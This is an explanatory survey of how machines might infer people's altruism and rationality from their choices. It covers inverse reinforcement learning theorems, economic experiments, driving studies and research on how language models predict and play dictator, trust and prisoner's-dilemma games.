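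The proof that any reward function can fit observed behaviour is rigorous, but the claim that sensible explanations are longer rests on an informal argument. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

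### Does it help that some choices are obvious?

Russell replied to this argument on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He agreed it was logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves. But if someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, nobody concludes that they wanted the coal. Russell proposed assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can work from these cases to harder ones. He did not think that he and Armstrong radically disagreed, and minimal rationality is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

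It deals well with the reversed altruist. Keeping 10 dollars is obviously better than throwing 5 away, and someone who nearly always keeps the money probably wants it.

An observer can't call splitting the money obviously right or wrong without knowing or assuming λ, how much the person cares about others. An egoist finds it obvious that they should keep all 10 dollars, while someone with a λ of 2 finds it just as obvious that they should split the money.

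The observer can instead estimate β from choices where the better option is obvious, then use it to interpret the disputed choice. Suppose a person throws money away 1 percent of the time and splits it with a stranger 40 percent of the time. Throwing money away that rarely implies a β of 0.92. If the same β applies to splitting, λ is 0.91. But deciding what to share with a stranger is harder than deciding not to waste money, so people may well do it less reliably. If β is only a tenth as large for splitting, λ is 0.12. The estimate of λ therefore depends almost entirely on how much harder the observer assumes the second decision is.

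Some obvious choices give direct evidence about altruism. Witzig's students sometimes had to choose between giving money to another person at no cost and leaving both of them with nothing. An egoist would be indifferent and might choose at random. Students who saw plain amounts gave in 99 percent of these choices. When they could take more for themselves than the other person would get, they took it 98 percent of the time. Assuming minimal rationality, these choices imply that nearly all the students had a λ above 0, the value for a pure egoist, and below 1, the value for a saint. They don't show where in that range each student was, so the hard choices still matter.

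### Altruists who act selfishly on purpose

Minimal rationality also fails when people have a good reason to hide how much they care. *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision* (Hahn and Ritz, 2014) analyses two players who each contribute to something both enjoy. When one contributes more, the other contributes less.

Suppose Maria and her neighbour share a garden. If they work X hours between them, each gets a benefit of 12X − X²/2. Each also bears a cost of half the square of their own hours. The neighbour is entirely selfish, and works half an hour less for every extra hour that Maria works. Maria can commit in advance to acting as if she had a particular λ:

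| λ that Maria acts on | Maria's hours | Neighbour's hours | Maria's own well-being | Neighbour's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 112.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 113.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 112.5 |

If Maria's true λ is 1, she wants the total to be as large as possible, and she does best by acting as if her λ were 0.5. If her true λ is 0.5, she should act as if she didn't care about others at all. That gives her an overall utility of 56 + 0.5 × 56 = 84, compared with 83 if she acts on her true λ. Someone watching her would see a perfectly consistent egoist, however long they watched.

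Hahn and Ritz prove that in their model, unless both players are completely altruistic, both do best by acting more selfishly than they feel. They give the example of a parent who would like to help with homework four days out of five but helps on only two, because the child works less when the parent helps more. They warn that social preferences will generally be difficult to infer from behaviour.

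Their result requires the other person to see the commitment and believe it. If the neighbour decided how long to work without knowing Maria's plans, Maria would gain nothing by holding back. The result also requires one person's effort to replace the other's. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example where each player's effort made the other's more productive, players gained from being known to be altruists. So an observer cannot simply add a fixed amount to everyone's apparent λ. A better test of Maria's concern is what she does after the neighbour has finished for the week and can no longer cut back.

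### Learning how people go wrong

The Boltzmann model works badly for people who make the same mistake every time, because it treats repetition as evidence of what they want. Much recent work therefore tries to learn people's mistakes as well as their preferences. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and infers the memory problems from what people do. The method requires the observer to know how the environment works, and the researchers say their memory model is probably too simple for real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly infers what people fail to notice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that behaviour stays the same over time, to handle people who are still learning.

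*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) suggests a method that could be useful for modelling altruism. Most methods use one β for everything a person might care about, but this one uses a separate β for each feature of an outcome, because people attend to some features and overlook others. Suppose a giver has a λ of 0.8 but responds only half as strongly to the recipient's payoff as they would with full attention. A model with one β would estimate their λ as 0.4. The robot instead asks the person for new demonstrations in which they attend to the neglected feature, and assumes that they are now reliable about it.

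That assumption is easier to accept for a robot's path around a table than for a gift. Someone who gives more after a machine mentions the recipient may have overlooked the recipient before, or may feel pressured to give. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further, arguing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. It cites evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options. If this is right, there may be no fixed λ to separate from the mistakes, and a machine that asks about the recipient helps shape how much the user cares.

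Developers face a similar problem when they train chat assistants on people's judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses reward models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each judgement, so that those likely to reflect a bias count for less. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and people's insensitivity to the number of victims may not be one.

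Learning preferences and mistakes together can improve predictions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on AI agents that the researchers had instructed to hold particular preferences. A model that estimated both the agents' preferences and their imperfections generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed the agents pursued the intended preferences perfectly. It also did better than a model that assumed the intended preferences but allowed for imprecise choices. This is good evidence against assuming perfect choice, but it doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because their rival explanations all predict choices equally well.

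*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an observer who watches someone in sufficiently varied environments can learn a reward function that works in new environments, even if the observer cannot identify that function completely.

The 10-dollar example shows when a wrong β is harmless. Suppose a machine watches the careless egoist and wrongly assumes a β of 1. If it also assumes that each of the egoist's own dollars is worth one unit to them, it can explain the splits only with a λ of 0.92. Suppose instead that it also sees how often the egoist throws money away, and can estimate how much the egoist values both their own dollars and the recipient's. It will then estimate 0.081 for the egoist's own dollars and 0 for the recipient's. The scale is wrong, but λ is the second value divided by the first, so the machine still correctly estimates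 λ as 0.

This works because the egoist is equally careless in both choices. If β varies from one choice to the next, the error no longer cancels. β can also vary between people. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines when a mismatch between people's choices and the values they state proves that their preferences are unstable. If we assume only that each person's mistakes are as likely to go one way as the other, stable preferences can produce a wide range of mismatches. The range is narrower if we also assume that people's mistakes are unrelated to their preferences. This second assumption would be false for giving if, for instance, generous people decided more hastily.

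## Estimating altruism by watching people in different company

Suppose Nora shares an office with one colleague at a time, and she usually puts the radio on when Omar is there. She may like the radio herself, or she may put it on because Omar likes it. An observer who watched the two of them for another year still wouldn't know which, but might find out by watching Nora for a few days with a colleague who can't stand the radio.

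Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem and a method for estimating λ. They assume that in a group of n people, each person acts to maximise, over time:

overall utility = own reward + λ × (sum of the others' own rewards) / (n − 1)

A person's own reward is their well-being at a given moment. Each person has their own λ and applies it to everyone they meet. Because the formula averages over the others, a person with a λ of 0.5 puts a weight of 0.5 on a single companion but only 0.25 on each of two. If everyone's λ is −1, the utilities add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone's λ is n − 1, they all want to maximise the same total and act as a team.

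### One companion leaves too many explanations

Suppose having the radio on is worth 4 to Omar, and Nora chooses as if it were worth 3 to her overall. Her own enjoyment plus 4λ must equal 3, which many combinations of enjoyment and λ satisfy. These lead to very different predictions about what Nora will choose when she is with Petra, to whom the radio is worth −2. The last column uses the Boltzmann choice model with a β of 1.

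| Nora's λ | Radio's value to Nora herself | Overall value with Omar | Overall value with Petra | How often she puts it on with Petra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 5% |

If Nora puts the radio on half the time when she is with Petra, her λ is 0.5 and she mildly enjoys the radio.

This calculation takes Omar's and Petra's tastes as given. An observer usually has to infer those too, from the choices of people who may themselves be trying to please Nora. Suppose Nora and Omar each decide about the radio on different days, and likewise about the heating and the window. Each kind of decision gives the observer two facts, how strongly Nora and Omar each lean one way, but it also adds two unknown tastes. The two λs are unknown too, so there are always two more unknowns than facts, however many kinds of decision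 the observer sees.

If the observer watches all three pairs, each kind of decision gives six facts and adds three unknown tastes. The three λs are also unknown, but they stay the same across kinds of decision. One kind of decision therefore gives six facts for six unknowns, two kinds give twelve facts for nine unknowns, and each further kind adds three more facts than unknowns.

### What the theorem adds

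In an office or a kitchen, what one person does also changes the situation that everyone faces next. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can still separate people's altruism from their own wants in games of this kind by watching them in different company. If the observer sees n + 1 people in groups of n, with each person in at least two sufficiently different groups, their behaviour determines every λ exactly and every own reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 10 to Nora's enjoyment of every outcome would not change any of her choices. When people meet in pairs, three people and three pairs can be enough.

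Two groups are sufficiently different if the same actions by a person would lead to different outcomes in each. If Omar and Petra always did the same things, the observer would learn nothing from replacing one with the other.

Even an observer who already knows everyone's λ needs to watch people in a second group. If a traveller is paid for each step towards home and charged the same for each step back, the best route never changes, so nobody could detect the payments by watching the route. A person's own rewards can include terms that work like these payments. Watching the person in a second group exposes those terms because the same action then leads to a different outcome.

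Villin and Dimitrakakis prove the theorem by showing that no other value of λ fits. Suppose the observer has the right answer and tries raising Nora's λ from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing any prediction. A change in her expectations about the future or in her own wants would have to cancel the extra concern for her colleagues. Her expectations can't cancel it, because once the observer has seen her with two different groups, they can only shift by the same amount in every situation, while the extra concern is larger in situations that suit her colleagues. Her own wants can't cancel it either, because they have to be the same whether she is with Omar or Petra, and a change that cancels the extra concern for Omar is the wrong change for Petra.

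The observer could instead shrink the colleagues' wants to 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8) of their size, so that the larger λ multiplies smaller rewards. But the observer has also watched Omar and Petra make their own choices, and they would choose less decisively if they cared only 62.5 percent as much about everything. The argument works only if the companions care how things turn out, because Nora's λ would not affect how she treated someone who was equally content whatever happened.

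The theorem assumes that everyone makes Boltzmann choices given what the others do, with a known β, and that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is. Because it assumes how people choose, it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If we reversed both what everyone wants and how they choose, their behaviour and their λs would stay the same. Watching Nora in different company can therefore show how much weight she gives to Omar's wants, but not that either of them wants what they appear to want.

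### From recordings to estimates

In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, and Villin and Dimitrakakis accept that it is hard to check whether two groups differ enough. They prefer to look for explanations that fit all the available groups reasonably well.

The program first uses the recorded actions in each group to sample many plausible policies, without assuming anything about what people want. A policy lists how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. If Nora put the radio on in 5 of 10 sessions with Petra, most of the sampled policies would have her putting it on about half the time, and a few would have her doing so much more or less often.

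The program then tries out different own rewards and λs. For each proposal, it calculates what a Boltzmann chooser with those wants would do, given how the others actually behave, and compares this with the sampled policies. The further apart they are, the less likely the proposal:

probability of a proposal ∝ prior probability × exp(−c × gap)

The number c sets how closely the observer expects people to follow their wants. Suppose Nora's policy is to put the radio on half the time with Petra. A λ of 0.5 predicts exactly that, so its gap is 0. A λ of 0 predicts 95 percent, which gives a gap of 0.86, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If c is 5 and both values of λ were equally likely to begin with, 0 ends up about 1.4 percent as probable as 0.5.

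The program multiplies the scores from all the groups, so a proposal that fits Nora's behaviour with Omar but not with Petra drops out. It also averages over many values of β, so the observer doesn't have to know how careless people are.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried measuring the gap as the amount someone could gain by switching to their best action. A third version, which they call the direct method, skips the policies and calculates how likely the recorded actions would be if everyone made Boltzmann choices. It took about 16 times as long as the preferred method because it has to repeatedly work out what behaviour a whole group would settle into.

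### Results in simulated games

In the main test, four simulated agents played randomly generated games in groups of three. Each agent had a random λ between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. The researchers also tested two methods from other researchers, Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning and Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning. They scaled the error in λ so that random guessing would give an error of 1.

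| Method | Error in λ, several groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Same method, gap measured by possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Marginal Q-learning | – | 0.855 |
| Adversarial method | – | 3.313 |

Using observations from several groups cut the preferred method's error by more than 90%. The researchers did not extend the two rival methods to several groups, so the fair comparison is with the preferred method's single-group error of 0.352. That is still lower than either rival's error, even though the rivals were given the true β.

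The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, which is unexpected given the theorem. The simulated agents behaved exactly as this method assumes, which may have helped. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 may also have ruled out many wrong explanations. In a second set of games, with four players, the direct method's estimates got worse as the number of recordings grew. No method estimated altruism well from a single group in these games, but using five groups helped a great deal.

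Even the best result would be too imprecise to use on people. If random guessing means picking any λ from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. The average λs that economists estimate in experiments range only from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a miss of that size could make an average dictator look like an egoist.

In another test, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen where three chefs make tomato soup, two to a shift. One wants to cook soups, one to deliver them and one to do both. Each chef's λ is between −0.25 and 0, so some will give up a little of what they want to get in a colleague's way, for example by blocking the pot.

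After estimating what the chefs wanted, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. The AI pursued the replaced chef's estimated own rewards plus λ times the remaining chef's, with λ chosen by the researchers. When the estimates came from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost exactly as well as with a partner that knew everyone's true rewards. This held for partners ranging from hostile to generous, although none of the chefs in the recordings cared about a colleague. The error in the remaining chef's performance was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the same method learned from one pair and 0.450 with marginal Q-learning.

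With marginal Q-learning, raising the AI's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. The office example shows how this can happen. Suppose Petra's λ is 1. She dislikes the radio but puts it on for Omar, because −2 + 4 is more than 0. An assistant that mistook this for her own taste would play the radio when she was alone, and would do so more often the more weight it gave her wishes.

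### Favourites and misunderstandings

All the agents in these tests were programs built to follow the formula. The same is true of related work such as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much weight each agent gives to several values. It tests its method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing a route. Real people depart from the formula in ways that could mislead the observer.

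People have favourites. Suppose Nora's λ is 1 for Petra and 0 for Omar, and the radio is worth 1 to her. She acts as if it were worth 1 overall with Omar and −1 with Petra. An observer who assumes a single λ would conclude that it is 1/3 and that the radio is worth −1/3 to her. The observer would think she dislikes the radio and cares mildly about everyone, when she likes the radio and is devoted to Petra.

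Villin and Dimitrakakis say they made this assumption to keep the setting simple and could relax it. In the office, a separate λ for each colleague would mean six λs instead of three, so the observer would need to see at least three kinds of decision before the facts outnumbered the unknowns. That is feasible, but the observer has to know to look for favourites. Someone who both loves and envies a colleague could still look indifferent to them.

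The formula also assumes that people know what the others want. Suppose Nora believes that Petra enjoys the radio as much as Omar does. With a λ of 0.5, she acts as if the radio were worth 3 whether she is with Omar or Petra. The observer, who knows that Petra hates it, concludes that Nora has a λ of 0 and loves the radio. The method makes Nora look selfish, although she cares about Petra and has misunderstood what she likes.

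Villin and Dimitrakakis think the assumption is reasonable for people who know each other well. They need it because people still learning what others wanted would keep changing their behaviour.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows how an agent can act on social preferences without seeing anyone else's reward. Each simulated agent learns to predict its own rewards, then observes what others are doing and estimates their rewards as what it would get in their place. The researchers put these estimates into standard formulas for social preferences, including a simple weight on others' rewards and Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion.

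In one game, five agents are in a room whose door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same moment. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, and each that reaches the open door gains 10. The best total is 20 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull the lever and the other two leave. Selfish learners never pulled the lever. The best agents that used themselves as a model for judging others reached 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

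In another game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. The most productive agents with access to true rewards gathered 1,530 apples, but the poorest of the five got none. Inequality-averse agents that judged others by themselves gathered about 12 percent fewer, but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. In a third game, where agents must leave apples on the trees for more to grow, those with access to true rewards gathered more, but the extra apples went almost entirely to one agent.

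These agents all wanted the same things, so each could usually judge accurately what the others wanted from what it wanted itself. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five, the group still cooperated, but those two got about as many apples as everyone else. The split was no better among agents that could see the true rewards. If people judge others in a similar way and Nora loves the radio, she may play it to please Petra, assuming Petra loves it too. An observer would then have to estimate both what Petra wants and what Nora thinks Petra wants.

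### Estimating how much drivers care

Traffic provides recordings of real people who have to deal with one stranger after another. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used them to estimate each driver's social value orientation, a psychologists' measure of how someone trades off their own outcomes against another person's. It takes the form of an angle φ:

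utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

Dividing by cos φ turns this into the familiar formula with λ = tan φ. An egoist has an angle of 0°, a driver who weighs both drivers equally has 45° (a λ of 1), and a driver who wants the other to do badly as much as they want to do well themselves has −45° (a λ of −1). A driver at 90° cares only about the other driver.

The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what drivers in general want, such as making progress and keeping their distance from other cars. Their program then predicts the path a driver would take at each possible angle and gives more weight to the angles whose predictions are closest to the actual path. If an oncoming driver slows down to let another car turn, for example, that driver's angle is probably well above 0°.

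They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a US highway:

| Assumption about drivers | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Each treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane | 1.000 |
| They respond to one another, and all are egoists | 0.947 |
| Each has a fixed angle, the best one for that merge | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that the program keeps updating | 0.753 |

The researchers report a 25 percent reduction in error. Part of this comes from modelling how drivers respond to one another, which helps even if every driver is an egoist. Estimating the angles reduced the error by about 20 percent compared with the egoist model, so allowing for some concern for others clearly improves the predictions.

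It is less clear whether the angle measures concern for others. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looks egoistic at first and leaves no gap. A few seconds later the driver drops back to let the other car in and looks much more generous, then closes up and looks egoistic again. Merging drivers also look more competitive than those already in the lane, although the same person merges on one stretch of road and lets others in on the next.

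Social value orientation is much steadier than this when measured directly. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) had 1,009 Americans make six choices about dividing points with a stranger, and repeated the test over four years with those who stayed. The rank correlation between the first test and a later one was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same rank. Whether people took the stranger into account at all was more stable than how much they did so. When a driver's estimate swings from egoist to altruist and back within seconds, it is probably reflecting the state of the traffic rather than a change in the driver's values.

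Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, found more evidence of this at a junction in Shanghai, where drivers turning left have to cross the path of oncoming cars. They recorded 613 encounters between a turning driver and an oncoming one. They estimated how much each driver cared about keeping the cars apart, compared with getting through the junction quickly. They treated keeping apart as a shared reward, rather than dividing rewards into own and other, because avoiding a crash benefits both drivers. Using these estimates reduced the average error in predicting the next 1.2 seconds by 9 percent.

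Oncoming drivers, who had the right of way, looked nearly selfish, while turning drivers who waited looked cooperative. Turning drivers who went first fell into two groups, one cooperative and one competitive, but the competitive drivers did not pass significantly closer to the oncoming cars. They also tended to start with more time to spare, about 3.5 seconds compared with 2.8, though the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.07).

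Zhao and colleagues suggest that drivers can speed up to show they are going first. In one encounter, an oncoming driver slowed down to offer a gap and the turning driver accelerated to take it. The model scored the acceleration as competitive, though the oncoming driver probably wanted the offer accepted quickly.

Engineers still use the idea, because a prediction can be useful even if the angle isn't a trait. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) describes a controller that estimates whether other drivers intend to cooperate. The controller completed all 75 merges in a test on recorded highway traffic. *SocialTraj* (2025) builds each vehicle's angle into a newer kind of prediction model, and assumes only that the angle stays consistent for a short time.

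*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the single angle because it can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone, including themselves. It also points out that drivers can't see where others are trying to go. Their concern for others can therefore cover only what they can guess, such as safety and comfort. This is the same problem as with Nora and Petra, since drivers rarely know each other well.

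None of these driving studies uses changes of company in the way the theorem requires. The Shanghai recordings come close, because the turning drivers met about three oncoming cars each on average. But there were more oncoming drivers than encounters, so few of those drivers can have appeared twice, and the theorem requires everyone to be observed in at least two groups. A household robot would be better placed, since it sees the same few people in many combinations, but the assumption that everyone has the same λ is least plausible in a family.

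## How selfish language models take people to be

An assistant with a new user has no record of that person's choices, so it has to start from a general picture of people. The language models behind today's chat assistants contain no explicit λ. Any assumptions about human selfishness in these models come from their training, first on text that people wrote and then on people's ratings of their responses.

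Researchers can directly test how selfish a language model takes people to be by asking it how much of $10 a stranger would give away. They can also give the model the $10 and see what it does, or ask it what a user with $10 should do, but these test the model's own behavior and its advice. The three results may differ, since a model might predict that a stranger would keep the money but give some away itself, or keep the money but advise a user to share it.

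### Predicting how much people give

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 dictator games that people in 12 countries had played. They gave each set to a chatbot and asked how many of 1,000 imagined people facing the decision would make each choice. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat often misunderstood the task, so the results mainly concern OpenAI's GPT-4.

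In the 94 ordinary dictator games, people gave away 30.6 percent on average, but GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94. In the logarithmic formula from earlier, a giver who passes on 30.6 percent has a λ of 0.44, and one who passes on 42.4 percent has a λ of 0.74. For 41 of the studies, Capraro and colleagues could compare the whole spread of choices:

| Choice | People who made it | GPT-4's prediction |
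|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly identified these as the popular choices, but it predicted too few egoists, too few equal splitters and far too many altruists. It also correctly predicted that fewer dictators would give if they could take money as well, but it predicted an average gift of about 18 percent in those games, when dictators actually took about 17 percent on average. In a version where dictators could only keep all the money or "boost" the other person by giving it all away, 5 percent gave it away, while GPT-4 predicted that 37 percent would.

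GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of many of these experiments. The bias remained when the researchers kept only studies that were online before that data ended. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), reports the same optimistic bias in GPT-4o. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not have this bias.

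### Predicting how rational people are

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict what a person would choose when offered gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gamble people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Models that answered without reasoning followed the rule less closely but predicted people no better, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers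 closer to what people had chosen.

"Rational" here means only choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 breaks this rule, but expected utility theory allows that choice, just as it allowed Russell's students to refuse a small chance of a billion. The language models' predictions of people's choices were wrong whether or not those choices count as rational in a broader sense.

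Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task of inferring what someone likes from their choices. The models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People make these judgements as if others chose rationally, although people often don't choose that way. Someone who checks an assistant's conclusions against common sense may therefore not notice when it wrongly assumes that a choice was rational.

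Models from 2025 make a similar mistake in the "beauty contest", a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. But people typically guess around 37 in the first round, so the winning number in the two-thirds version is about 25, and a player who expects perfect reasoning loses. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game in *Strategizing with AI*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart", whether they thought their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models.

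A model can overestimate both people's rationality and their generosity without contradiction, because a rational person can be generous to any degree. In the terms of the Boltzmann choice model, Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate β, which measures rationality, and Capraro and colleagues found that they overestimate λ, which measures generosity. The first error could cause the second when an assistant learns about a user from their choices. The observer who assumed that the careless egoist had a β of 1 inferred a λ of 0.92 from accidental gifts. Neither study tests whether the first error causes the second in language models.

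### What models do when they play

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) measured both how GPT-4o played games and how it predicted others would play. They had it play three games 50 times each, with six sets of payoffs per game, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but the second player always earns more by defecting. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then returns a share or keeps everything. In this version of the ultimatum game, the first player proposes either an equal split or one that favours themselves.

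| Choice | People did this | People expected it of others | GPT-4o did this | GPT-4o expected it of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| Return cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| Invest | 44% | 42% | 97% | 59% |
| Return money | 33% | 28% | 95% | 64% |
| Propose an equal split | 51% | 50% | 96% | 61% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 83% | 92% | 63% |

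People expected others to behave roughly as they did themselves. GPT-4o cooperated almost every time but predicted that others would do so only about half the time, so its own choices are a poor guide to its predictions about people. Those predictions were still too generous in the first five rows, but in the last row it greatly overestimated how many people would refuse an unfair offer. The instructions didn't say who the other player was, however, so GPT-4o may not always have been predicting what a human would do.

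Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. These models almost never cooperated and predicted little cooperation from others. Since only about 30 percent of people cooperated, these low predictions may well be more accurate than GPT-4o's. The results also show that language models are not always optimistic about people.

How models play has changed a lot from one generation to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperate about 37 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. OpenAI's small models had become much less cooperative since GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated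 48.4 percent of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In the ultimatum game, Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that some models played almost selfishly, others played much like people, and some offered more than half.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through several games. None cooperated at human rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Eight of eleven matched people's first contributions to a common pot, but none matched their later ones. Small details can also change how a model plays. Listing the two options in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

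Some apparent matches with human behaviour may come from models remembering their training data. When Bin Tareaf gave players 40 points out of 100 for refusing an offer, only one model switched to refusing offers below 40 and accepting those above.

Even when a model's choices shift as people's would, the cause may differ. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Cues that also sway people, such as calling the purchase a treat, more than doubled how often the average model chose the premium product. In theory, these cues sway people by making them attend less to price and more to quality. The researchers could check ten of the models for these two changes, and found both in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue.

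### Training on what people actually chose

If text and ratings give a model a distorted picture of people, training it on records of real choices might correct that picture. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, and that it then predicted people's choices about as well as programs built to do so. So language models can learn to predict human choices that look irrational.

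Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained a language model on a large body of human behaviour in experiments so that it could predict what people do in many kinds of task. But a good average score would not show that Centaur accurately predicts how much people give, because it could predict choices about gambles very well and still overestimate generosity.

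What a model learns about people from one kind of choice may not help it predict another. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, had a language model turn records of people's play into short profiles that scored particular tendencies from 0 to 10. A second model then used the profiles to simulate new players under new rules. Within one type of game, a profile with a single well-chosen tendency predicted group results better than no profile, and adding more tendencies brought no clear benefit. Profiles from a different type of game sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile. An assistant that has only seen a user bargain may therefore know little about how that user gives to others.

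### Training a model to be selfish or partly Kantian

Lu and colleagues wanted to give GPT-4o consistent preferences of its own, rather than a better understanding of people's. They first told it to be selfish or moral, but it cooperated often under both instructions, and its choices still depended little on the payoffs. They then fine-tuned two versions, training each further on new examples. One learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy (a κ of 0.5).

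Each version learned from just 400 examples, all of them sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example showed the calculation step by step, assuming that 33 percent of players cooperate when they move first, 28 percent cooperate after the other player cooperates and 11 percent cooperate after the other player defects.

In one example, two cooperators get 81 each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Cooperating first is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 on average, and defecting first is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so even a selfish player cooperates first. A selfish player who moves second defects against a cooperator to get 90. If both players followed this strategy, they would average 62, but they would get 81 each if both returned cooperation, so a player with a κ of 0.5 returns it.

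| Choice | GPT-4o before | Self-interested version | Partly Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Return cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Return money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Propose an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
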